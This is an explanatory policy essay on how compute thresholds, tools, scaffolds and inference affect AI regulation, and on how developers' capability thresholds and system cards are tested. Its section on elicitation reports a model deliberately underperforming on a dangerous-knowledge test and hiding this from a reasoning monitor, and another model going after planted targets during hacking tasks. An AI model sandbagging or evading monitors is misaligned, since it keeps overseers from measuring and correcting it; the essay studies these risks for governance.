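| Toolformer: a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 | Factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | Over 13 | Long-form questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval: a database of text to consult | Over 43 | Predicting the next word in one dataset | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| LATS: a scaffold that explores and tests several solutions | Over 10 | Programming problems | None | About 80 |

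Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on questions about dates. It beat GPT-3 on the tasks in the table, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Its gain on other question-answering tests was over 7, but access to a translation system did not significantly improve its translation.

The WebGPT figure shows that giving a model eight times as many demonstrations of browsing helped more than making the model 13 times larger, but it does not isolate the effect of the browser. Davidson and colleagues have low confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative together. They also warn that researchers may choose tests that make their own technique look good.

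Even a modest gain can carry a system past a legal line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, and someone adds a tool with a gain of 5 on a dangerous task. On that task, the system performs like an unaided model trained with

5 × (5 × 10²⁴) = 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If tools improve a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is two and a half times the 10²⁵ threshold, but the model's recorded training compute is still 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same gain would lift any model trained with between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP past the threshold in effective compute, while leaving its recorded compute below it.

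By 2023, on an ordinary programming test, GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold had already outscored GPT-4 with a simple prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Davidson and colleagues use estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. If these are roughly right, the scaffold enabled a model below the EU's threshold to outscore one above it on that test.

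### Why a tool has no single gain

More training improves a model at a wide range of tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A tool can therefore produce a large gain on one task and none on another, as happened with Toolformer. So the 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the example does not measure the system's overall ability.

The gain also depends on how quickly unaided models improve at the task. In one rough estimate, Davidson and colleagues compared LATS, which scored 71 on a question-answering test, with a simpler agent that scored 32. On the same test, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with about ten times the training compute. If each further tenfold increase also adds 15 points, the 39-point improvement from LATS is worth

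10^(39/15) ≈ 400

times the compute. But if ten times the compute added 30 points, the same improvement would be worth a factor of only 20. A very large gain may therefore mean that extra training does little for the task, rather than that the tool does a great deal.

A tool's benefit can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute when the tool lets a model do something it otherwise couldn't do at all. For example, a model with no connection to a network can't break into it, however much it is trained, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to giving it a shell. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate a gain for agents that do things a bare model can't. They suggest comparing one agent with another instead, but they found little data for this.

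A gain measured on one generation of models also does not reliably carry over to the next. Larger models often benefit more from a given technique, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to use tools at all. A newer model may be able to do some of what earlier models needed a tool for, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could without Incalmo. A regulator therefore could not apply a figure from 2023 to a model released today.

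### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The law could in principle deal with added capability by giving duties to whoever adds it. Under the AI Act, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model, though in many cases its duties cover only the modification. The Act does not specify when this happens, so the European Commission has proposed that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

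A modification to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses one third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk.

Hardly any modifications use enough compute to meet the Commission's criterion. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was about 14%. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion at present and expects more to do so in future. Training Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the original compute, less than a 300th of what the criterion requires. Connecting a tool through a scaffold can involve no training at all, in which case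 it cannot meet the criterion, however much it adds to the system's capabilities.

The one-third figure is only indicative, but the broader test does not leave room for tools either, because it concerns changes to the model and a tool leaves the weights unchanged. The Commission says a firm that builds a model into a product may be the provider of the resulting system, with whatever duties the Act attaches to systems. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

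The Commission's compute criterion does not cover tools, but its reasoning applies to some of them. The Commission argues that a model's original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. The provider may be equally unable to foresee what a specialist toolkit built by another firm after the model's release will do. Compute is a fairly good guide to how much a modifier has retrained a model, but it does not measure capability added by other means.

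### Capability from inference

Thresholds based on training compute also leave out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute (0.7 orders of magnitude).

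Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and a user gives it 10,000 times the normal amount of inference, which is four tenfold increases. The exponent rises from 24 to

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is above the EU, California and New York thresholds, although the model itself is below all of them. Ord gives a similar example and concludes that inference threatens to break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He also notes an important limit. Many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point, and someone who simply gave an older model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. However, he expected developers to keep raising that limit, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

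Some scaffolds work largely by using more inference. LATS uses about 80 times as much inference as a single answer, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to about 21 times as much training compute. That is more than the tenfold gain that Davidson and colleagues could establish for LATS, so the extra inference might account for the whole gain. But Toolformer's gain was equivalent to over 20 times as much training compute, with no increase in inference. A threshold that counted inference as well as training would therefore still miss much of the capability that tools supply.

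Ord doubts that lawmakers could simply add inference compute to the threshold. A model has a single value for training compute, but its inference compute depends on how each user runs it, so the law would be regulating dangerous uses instead of dangerous objects. As a possible compromise, he suggests that the law cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model above perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP whose developer has trained it to benefit from large amounts of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries.

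Lawmakers might also try to count tools by multiplying a model's training compute by the compute-equivalent gain from the best tools available. Heim and Koessler considered a related measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They advise regulators against it because its value depends on which test is chosen and when in the model's life the test is run. A developer could also train a model to do badly on that test. A threshold based on compute-equivalent gain would have the same problems, and a model's adjusted compute would change whenever somebody released a better tool.

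According to Ansari's summary, Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objected that thresholds ignore capability that arises from how people use a model. Heim and Koessler agree that Hooker raises relevant difficulties but think she overlooks the limited purpose that a threshold can serve.

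### The case for a buffer and a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators set training-compute thresholds based on what enhanced systems can do, not on the abilities of bare models. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP becomes worrying once it has good tools and prompts, the threshold should be at or below 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the bare model seems harmless. Since people will invent better enhancements, regulators can also lower the threshold by roughly another factor of ten as a safety buffer.

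They also give compute a modest role. When a model exceeds the threshold, the government should be alerted and the developer should have to investigate the risks. Tests of the model's capabilities should then largely determine which protections it needs. Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary can lapse, and most AI rules should not depend on compute. On this view, many complaints fault thresholds for failing to do something they were never meant to do.

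Setting a compute threshold below the level of concern can leave enough of a buffer even if tools add a lot. Suppose regulators worry about any system that performs like an unaided model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and set the threshold at 10²⁵. For a model just under the threshold to become worrying, tools would have to improve it as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. The equivalent increase would be 100-fold for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000-fold for one trained with 10²³. Tools can therefore help small models more than large ones without bringing them to the level of concern, as long as the gain does not grow too quickly as models get smaller.

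Some gains in the historical table exceed a factor of 10. With a gain of 20, this buffer would miss models trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. That would be practical if no tool had a much larger gain. Heim and Koessler think gains are limited for the foreseeable future, and that an enhanced model is unlikely to match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also point out that some enhancements work better with larger models. If so, the models trained with the most compute will usually remain the most capable once all models have tools, and a compute threshold will still identify them.

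There is little evidence for a limit on how much enhancements can add. Heim and Koessler cite Davidson and colleagues, who say the combined effect of enhancements is unclear. WebGPT combined with a method for choosing the best of several answers had a gain of over 220 on one test of truthfulness, though Davidson and colleagues doubt such high figures. They suspect that returns diminish with each added enhancement, but they lacked the data to check. Their estimates also leave out agents that do things no bare model can do, including the kind of attack system that a threshold ought to catch.

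Whether gains grow with model size probably depends on how the tool helps. Larger models usually have more latent capability for a scaffold to elicit. Prompting models to reason step by step, for example, generally helped larger models more. A tool that supplies capability the model lacks can help a weaker model more than a strong one, if the weaker model can operate it, as small models could operate Incalmo.

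In the extreme case, a tool brings every model that can operate it to the same level of capability. If that level matches an unaided model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the tool is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a 1,000-fold increase for one trained with 10²³. The gain is inversely proportional to the model's training compute, so a large enough buffer must lower the threshold below the training compute of the smallest model that can operate the tool.

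A threshold as low as 10²³ operations would lose the advantages that made compute an attractive measure. Training at that scale costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the law would cover many small firms and university laboratories. It would also do little to reduce the danger, because most of the dangerous ability would be in the tool and people could already download many suitable models.

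Larger models remain ahead, but a small model with the right toolkit is still dangerous if it can break into a hospital's network. However, Incalmo's test networks were undefended, and the choice of model mattered far more in Anthropic's tests of building exploits. A training-compute threshold is more likely to work for abilities like exploit building. Even there, it works only if the stronger model used more compute, and the published results do not give the training compute of either Mythos or Opus 4.6.

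Using a compute threshold only as a first filter handles false positives much better than false negatives. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, later tests can show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. If a dangerous system falls below the threshold, those tests may never happen, because exceeding it is what triggers them. A crude filter is acceptable if it errs towards catching too much, but tools make this one more likely to miss dangerous systems. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold helps, but somebody has to notice the danger first. The law could also cover companies instead of individual models, for example based on their spending.

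### Checks while a system is running

Regulators could also watch how people use models after release. Ansari argues that training thresholds are useful for identifying models early but cannot govern what happens once people add scaffolds and inference. Inference-time governance instead applies rules and technical checks while a model is running. Ansari classifies 20 such mechanisms by whether they monitor use, verify a claim about the system or enforce a restriction. Proposals include controls on what an agent may do as it works and checks of a model's written reasoning.

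A company that runs a model on its own servers can address some of what a compute threshold misses. The customer's scaffold has to send tool results back to the model as text, so the company can often see that the model is directing a scanner at somebody's network, and can then refuse to continue. This works regardless of how much compute was used to train the model or where the tool came from.

Ansari finds that the technology needed for 15 of the 20 mechanisms is already in commercial use. This rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, not that the mechanism is ready to serve as regulation. It also assumes that the company cooperates and that users have low to medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a company with the resources of a state. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of them disagreed by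 one step on two.

Monitoring how a model is used is also harder in practice than monitoring training. A cloud company can question a customer who wants thousands of chips for a month, but a company running a popular model handles huge numbers of short requests, many from other programs. Inspecting those requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run does.

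Ansari's ratings cover models that large commercial providers run for their customers. When users download a model's weights and run it themselves, no such provider sees their requests, and they can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in protections. Small models are the easiest to run this way, and a specialist tool can give them capabilities that a training-compute threshold is meant to catch, so neither the threshold nor rules that rely on providers are likely to cover them.

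## What do developers' danger thresholds and test results describe?

A training-compute threshold identifies models for closer study, but someone still has to test what those models can do. Many developers have promised to do this themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies and includes capability thresholds among the elements those policies share. These thresholds can apply to the weights, the weights with tools, or the finished product, and the companies do not always make clear which they mean.

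### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. High means a significant increase in an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines levels of capability that call for precautions.

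Anthropic began with a similar approach. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company's original policy required particular protections at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Much of the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models. The Anthropic entry below comes from the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) and is a claim about existing models, not a threshold.

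| Source | Wording | Object |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | "The model can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Model |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical (one of two conditions) | "the model can be connected to tools and equipment" and do the whole job without people | Model with tools |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Model |
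| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (one of two conditions) | "A tool-augmented model can identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | Model with tools |
| Google DeepMind, general definition | "capability levels at which frontier AI models" pose severe risks without further precautions | Model |
| Anthropic, claim in a risk assessment | "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" | Model |

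A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI's 2025 wording of its condition on zero-day exploits refers to a "tool-augmented model", while the same condition in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with just "The model". The change probably makes little practical difference, since nobody can develop and test an exploit without a computer. But someone who read only the newer wording could reasonably think it described the weights alone.

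OpenAI's framework also uses its terms inconsistently. It describes thresholds as things an "AI system" might do, requires tests of every covered "model", and sets test scores that indicate when a "deployment" may have reached a threshold. This may just be loose drafting, but it leaves room for argument about a product that crosses a threshold because of its tools rather than its weights.

If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls on its weights and protections against misuse before outsiders can use it. OpenAI also requires protections against misaligned behaviour (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company.

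### Tools on, safeguards off

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what an attacker could get out of a model, so its framework calls for testing with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company intends to release the weights, the tests should also include fine-tuning, because outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model too.

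When deciding on a release, by contrast, OpenAI considers the ways severe harm could happen in that particular deployment and whether the safeguards there reduce the risk enough. It can argue, for example, that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors will catch abusers, or that only trustworthy people have access.

A developer can judge capability with tools on and safeguards off, and attribute the result to the model. It can then judge risk with safeguards on, and attribute the acceptable result to the deployment. There is good reason to turn safeguards off for the capability test, since otherwise it would measure how well the safeguards worked at the time. Safeguards can also fail later, because filters do not protect stolen weights and users sometimes find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

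Tools can affect judgements about both a model's capability and its safeguards. One possible safeguard against a misaligned model in OpenAI's framework is that the model lacks the permissions or connections it would need to do harm. A capability test run without those connections would be less informative. The safeguard works only where OpenAI controls the connections, and customers who build on the model can usually add more.

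### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined a model with a browser and a terminal. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI had warned in June about the biological weapons risk from its coming models, and ChatGPT agent was rated High for that risk. The rating applied to the model and its tools together.

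OpenAI's framework requires the company to assess any agentic system that substantially extends what its AI can do, and to reassess an existing model when significant new features make the earlier assessment outdated. Adding a browser can therefore lead to a new assessment even if the model's weights stay the same.

A High rating for the product does not show whether the model needed the browser and terminal to reach the threshold. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on the same weights without those tools. If the weights still reached the threshold, every product built on them would need similar safeguards. If they did not, OpenAI could concentrate its safeguards on products with those tools and on customers who can connect their own.

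The answer may also vary within biology. OpenAI's framework describes tests of whether a system gives useful information to someone making a weapon, and of whether it can use relevant tools directly. A model can do quite well on the first kind of test from what it learned in training, but it needs some connection to the outside world to use tools.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. By 1 September it had run more tests, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It said that with "the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

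Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into exploits. Mythos had taken full control in fewer than half of the cases, while Astra scored 100%. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, a description of each flaw, the fix and standard debugging tools, and counted the best results from five attempts. It also warned that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory.

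OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert assessments, it discovered flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built complete attacks from them. This is stronger evidence for the Critical rating than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered those flaws from training.

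Most people received a much more limited product. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it handles defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but that OpenAI blocks it from creating exploits. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Critical rating covers Astra at every level of access, although what a user can obtain from it differs greatly by level.

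Astra mostly fits the pattern of tools on and safeguards off. OpenAI notes that the results it published on 1 September reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default public configuration, so they may describe a version with safeguards relaxed rather than removed.

OpenAI also tests how the model behaves without the filters around it. On jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are safety results, but OpenAI attributes them to the model because training produced the behaviour.

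The Critical level imposes duties before a model is deployed. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, encrypted its saved versions and began monitoring all its internal use with tools. The 2025 framework went further, calling for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was rewriting the framework. It then described the protections it thought Astra needed and judged them sufficient for release. Outsiders can only partly check this reasoning, because OpenAI wrote the standard, designed many of the tests and made the decision.

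OpenAI has since described an approach that considers both the model and the system around it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal use and public release. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to. During training, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, the model's own behaviour and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI has used this process to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model.

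### One model under two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for each. OpenAI uses one name for a model that it offers with several levels of access. A buyer who compared only the names could think that OpenAI had one system and Anthropic had two models.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so the result of testing those weights with the safeguards off applies to both. The share of dangerous requests that get an answer depends on the safeguards, so it can differ between the two. Both need equally strong security against theft, because a thief would get the same weights from either service.

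Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5, makes a similar division. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without detection. It separately claims that certain kinds of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour are likely to be mitigated, and it thinks such harm is less likely from customers' use than from its own. The weights can be identical in both settings, but Anthropic's staff and its customers give a model different tasks and permissions.

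In November 2026, Anthropic went further than changing safeguards and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### What a result depends on

If a company reports that a model scored 60% on a dangerous task, a reader needs to know what the model had to work with. The Astra system card gives some of this information.

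| Condition | What OpenAI discloses about Astra |
|---|---|
| Tools | Named for several tests, including Python, web search and debugging tools |
| Scaffold | A general statement that OpenAI tried different scaffolds and prompts where relevant |
| Token budget and attempts | Five attempts per flaw on ExploitBench, at several levels of reasoning effort |
| Tester skill | The names of outside testers, such as Irregular for cyber and SecureBio for biology, and a description of some expert assessments |
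| Safeguard state | Biology scores with and without an adjustment for refusals, and some from a version that does not refuse |

The general statement that OpenAI tried several scaffolds is much less useful than a description of them would be. Changing only the scaffold moved Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by at least 35 percentage points, so readers cannot tell from the statement alone whether an attacker's scaffold would do better.

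Whether a model passes a threshold can depend on the state of its safeguards. OpenAI uses four written tests for the High level in biology and bases the score that suggests danger on how well human experts do. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated its score with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | As answered | Refusals counted as correct | Score that suggests High |
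|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passes two of the four tests as answered and three after the adjustment. The third is the multiple-choice test, where Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and the adjustment added 16. Counting all 16 as correct is deliberately cautious, but Astra still exceeds the threshold if we leave them out, with 38 of 44 correct, or about 86%.

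SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, leaves refusals out in this way. It tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's production filters off and reported 57.8% on its virology test. OpenAI's own figures were 55.8% and 63.1%. All three are well above 31%, so leaving refusals out does not affect the rating here, but a comparison between two companies' models could easily be wrong if the companies treated refusals differently.

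For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse requests. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. A score of 0.60 would suggest Critical capability. On a test about viruses and their hosts, which had a threshold of 0.75, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42. Refusals therefore do not seem to explain Astra's low scores on these tests, though the comparison is imperfect because the two versions may differ in other ways.

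One result gives a rough idea of what a tool contributes. Astra had to predict the outcomes of experiments on a virus used in gene therapy, and OpenAI gave it Python, web search and numerical descriptions of the sequences from a specialised protein model. Astra scored 0.528. A simple method based on a protein model of the same family scored 0.288 without Astra. Astra's score without tools isn't given, so we can't tell how much of the 0.528 came from Astra and how much from its tools. But the simple method shows that some of the score could be reached without Astra. Most system cards give readers no way to judge this.

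OpenAI and Anthropic used to call these documents model cards and now call them system cards. The newer name suits the contents better, since a good part of the Astra card concerns filters, monitoring and access. Yet OpenAI still organises the card around a model. In late September 2026 it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, to the card it had written for the model's launch. This avoids repeating the tests of the weights, but an agent that works all day with standing permissions differs a great deal from a chat window, and the risks that come from those permissions need their own tests.

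### The European standard for testers

In its Code of Practice, the European Union has tried to specify how hard a developer must look for dangerous abilities. The Code is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on severe risks, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but the evaluations it calls for involve systems.

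Measure 3.2 of the Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of the model, and Appendix 3 sets out how to do them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. Testers have to minimise the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. They also have to match the capabilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the setting where the developer expects it to be used. Their methods include giving the model more computation at run time, scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning it, and improving the prompts.

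The institute compared reports from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with this standard. The reported methods included flexible token limits in cyber tests and several attempts per question in some weapons tests. The comparison covers only what companies publish, so a missing entry may mean that the test was poor or that the report was short.

The requirement to match likely misusers changes the question. A tester could ask what a model can do with the best tools in the world, or what it can do with the tools in the box. The Code asks roughly what an actor with given resources could get out of it. The maximum over all systems that people could build on a model m then becomes

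C(m, r, t) = max score(s), over all systems s in S(m, r, t)

where S(m, r, t) contains the systems that an actor with resources r could build on the model at time t. Resources include money, skill, time and the kind of access the actor has, since someone with the weights can do more than someone with a chat account.

Which tools to count depends on which ones the attacker has. Claude Sonnet 4's result with a shell applies to an attacker who has only a shell, while its much higher result with the Incalmo toolkit applies to an attacker who has Incalmo. Incalmo's code is now public, so an attacker needs few extra resources to use it. A developer testing for realistic attackers should therefore include Incalmo or something as good.

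OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on what its models can do, because someone else may find a better scaffold. This is right for an attacker with at least the resources of OpenAI's testers. But a score obtained by specialists with excellent tools may overstate what a novice working alone could do with the model. A company that wants to know how much its model helps novices has to test novices, or at least give its testers a novice's tools.

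Estimating an attacker's resources takes judgement, and a developer that wants a reassuring result has an incentive to assume a weak attacker. The standard partly guards against this by also requiring state-of-the-art methods. Even so, two competent testers could disagree about whether a criminal group would pay for fine-tuning, or how many weeks it would spend on a scaffold.

A model can also make its score misleadingly low by deliberately underperforming, even when the tester has excellent tools. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI had asked for the deception, so the results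 are evidence of Astra's ability to deceive testers rather than its tendency to do so. But the company concluded that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably, so testers depend partly on other evidence that the model is trying.

### When a result expires

Suppose a developer tests a model in January, finds it below a threshold and releases it. In June an unrelated firm publishes a much better toolkit. The model's weights are the same, and the January score is still an accurate record of the test, but it may be wrong as an estimate of what an attacker can now do, because S(m, r, t) in the formula has grown.

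Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. If x is the model's score, T is the threshold and g is the most that better tools could add before the next test, the result should hold for that period as long as

x + g < T

The difficulty is g. Astra's adjusted score on the published laboratory protocols was 45.4%, about 9 points below the 54% threshold. That margin may be ample for a written test, where a scaffold can help only to a limited extent. It would be far too small for a long task such as breaking into a network, where small improvements at each step compound. Using the same margin for every test would therefore be a mistake.

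Developers have several ways of leaving a safety margin without calculating one. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although further laboratory studies could change this. In late 2025, according to Axios, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The rise shows that a narrow margin can be used up within months, though it doesn't show how quickly tools improve, because the scores come from different models.

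Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" and says that it applies protections before a model reaches one of its critical levels. In April 2026 it added another type of level, tracked capability levels, in some areas. The EU's Code also asks developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for improvements after the assessment and for abilities that testers may have missed.

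This kind of precaution takes little extra work if the company has already built the safeguards, and OpenAI notes that it can reuse many of them from one deployment to the next. It is more burdensome at the top of the scale, where treating a model as Critical can mean delaying its development. A company therefore has more reason to want an exact answer at that level.

Retesting can correct a margin that turns out to be too small. The simplest rule is to retest at fixed intervals. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from October 2024 until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, required a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured the improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. OpenAI's framework sets no such interval for outside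 tools, but OpenAI commits to watching for better elicitation methods and reassessing its evaluations "as needed".

Retesting after a relevant change can work better than retesting on a schedule. Retesting every six months is wasteful if nothing has changed, and too slow if someone releases a powerful toolkit the week after a test. But somebody has to notice the toolkit and decide that it matters. OpenAI's framework is more definite about changes the company makes itself, such as adding a major feature or allowing fine-tuning. A customer's new scaffold is not an OpenAI deployment, so it falls under the company's looser promise to watch for better methods.

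Tests also go out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older tests for High cyber capability because its models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. It also retired a biology test, partly because some versions of its models had inferred a fact about the answers from a name in the test's software. A developer that reuses an old test can therefore get a score that looks comparable with the previous one but means something different.

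A developer's options when a test result expires depend on how it released the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the product, so the margin has to last only until the next test. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can use a new test to warn them and others but cannot take the weights back. The margin then has to cover every tool anyone builds for as long as people keep using the model.

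## What does a comparison with internet access measure?

A model can score well on a test of dangerous knowledge without making anyone more dangerous. Some people who might misuse it could find the same information with a search engine, and others could not do the work even with the model's help. OpenAI's High threshold in biology allows for this by referring to "counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what a person would have had anyway, and some statutes exclude information that is already public. Researchers try to measure this extra help with uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet.

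### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit participants and assign them at random to two groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else that might affect the result, including things nobody thought to measure. The control group can use the internet, and the treatment group can use the internet and an AI system. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the people who score the results do not know who was in which group. Uplift is the difference between the two averages:

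U = Y(internet + AI) − Y(internet)

Here Y is a group's average score, or the share of its members who succeed. Some studies divide the two groups' values instead of subtracting them. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates.

Uplift depends on what each group can use, so the same AI system can have a different uplift when the control group changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such studies because the term doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates, or the direction of the effect.

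### Marginal risk and the release of weights

The case for comparing AI with what people already have is clearest in the debate over publishing model weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that what matters is marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the risk of misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An openly released model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but much of that information is also on the internet, and releasing a model that only repeats it adds little risk.

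Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. The analyst names the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add and asks how easily society could defend against the addition. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Six of seven published misuse studies left out or only partly completed some of these steps. Their conclusions may still be right, but the studies could not by themselves establish that open models had increased the risk.

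Using the same method in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions about different harms. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers and defenders already had tools for this. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable, in their judgement, because open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of a particular person. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the judgement about cybersecurity needs redoing.

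Marginal risk suits decisions about releasing a model's weights because publishing them is irreversible. Release would permanently add the model to the search engines, textbooks and earlier open models that people already have. Those will still exist if the developer withholds the weights, so counting their dangers against the new model would exaggerate how much risk withholding it could prevent.

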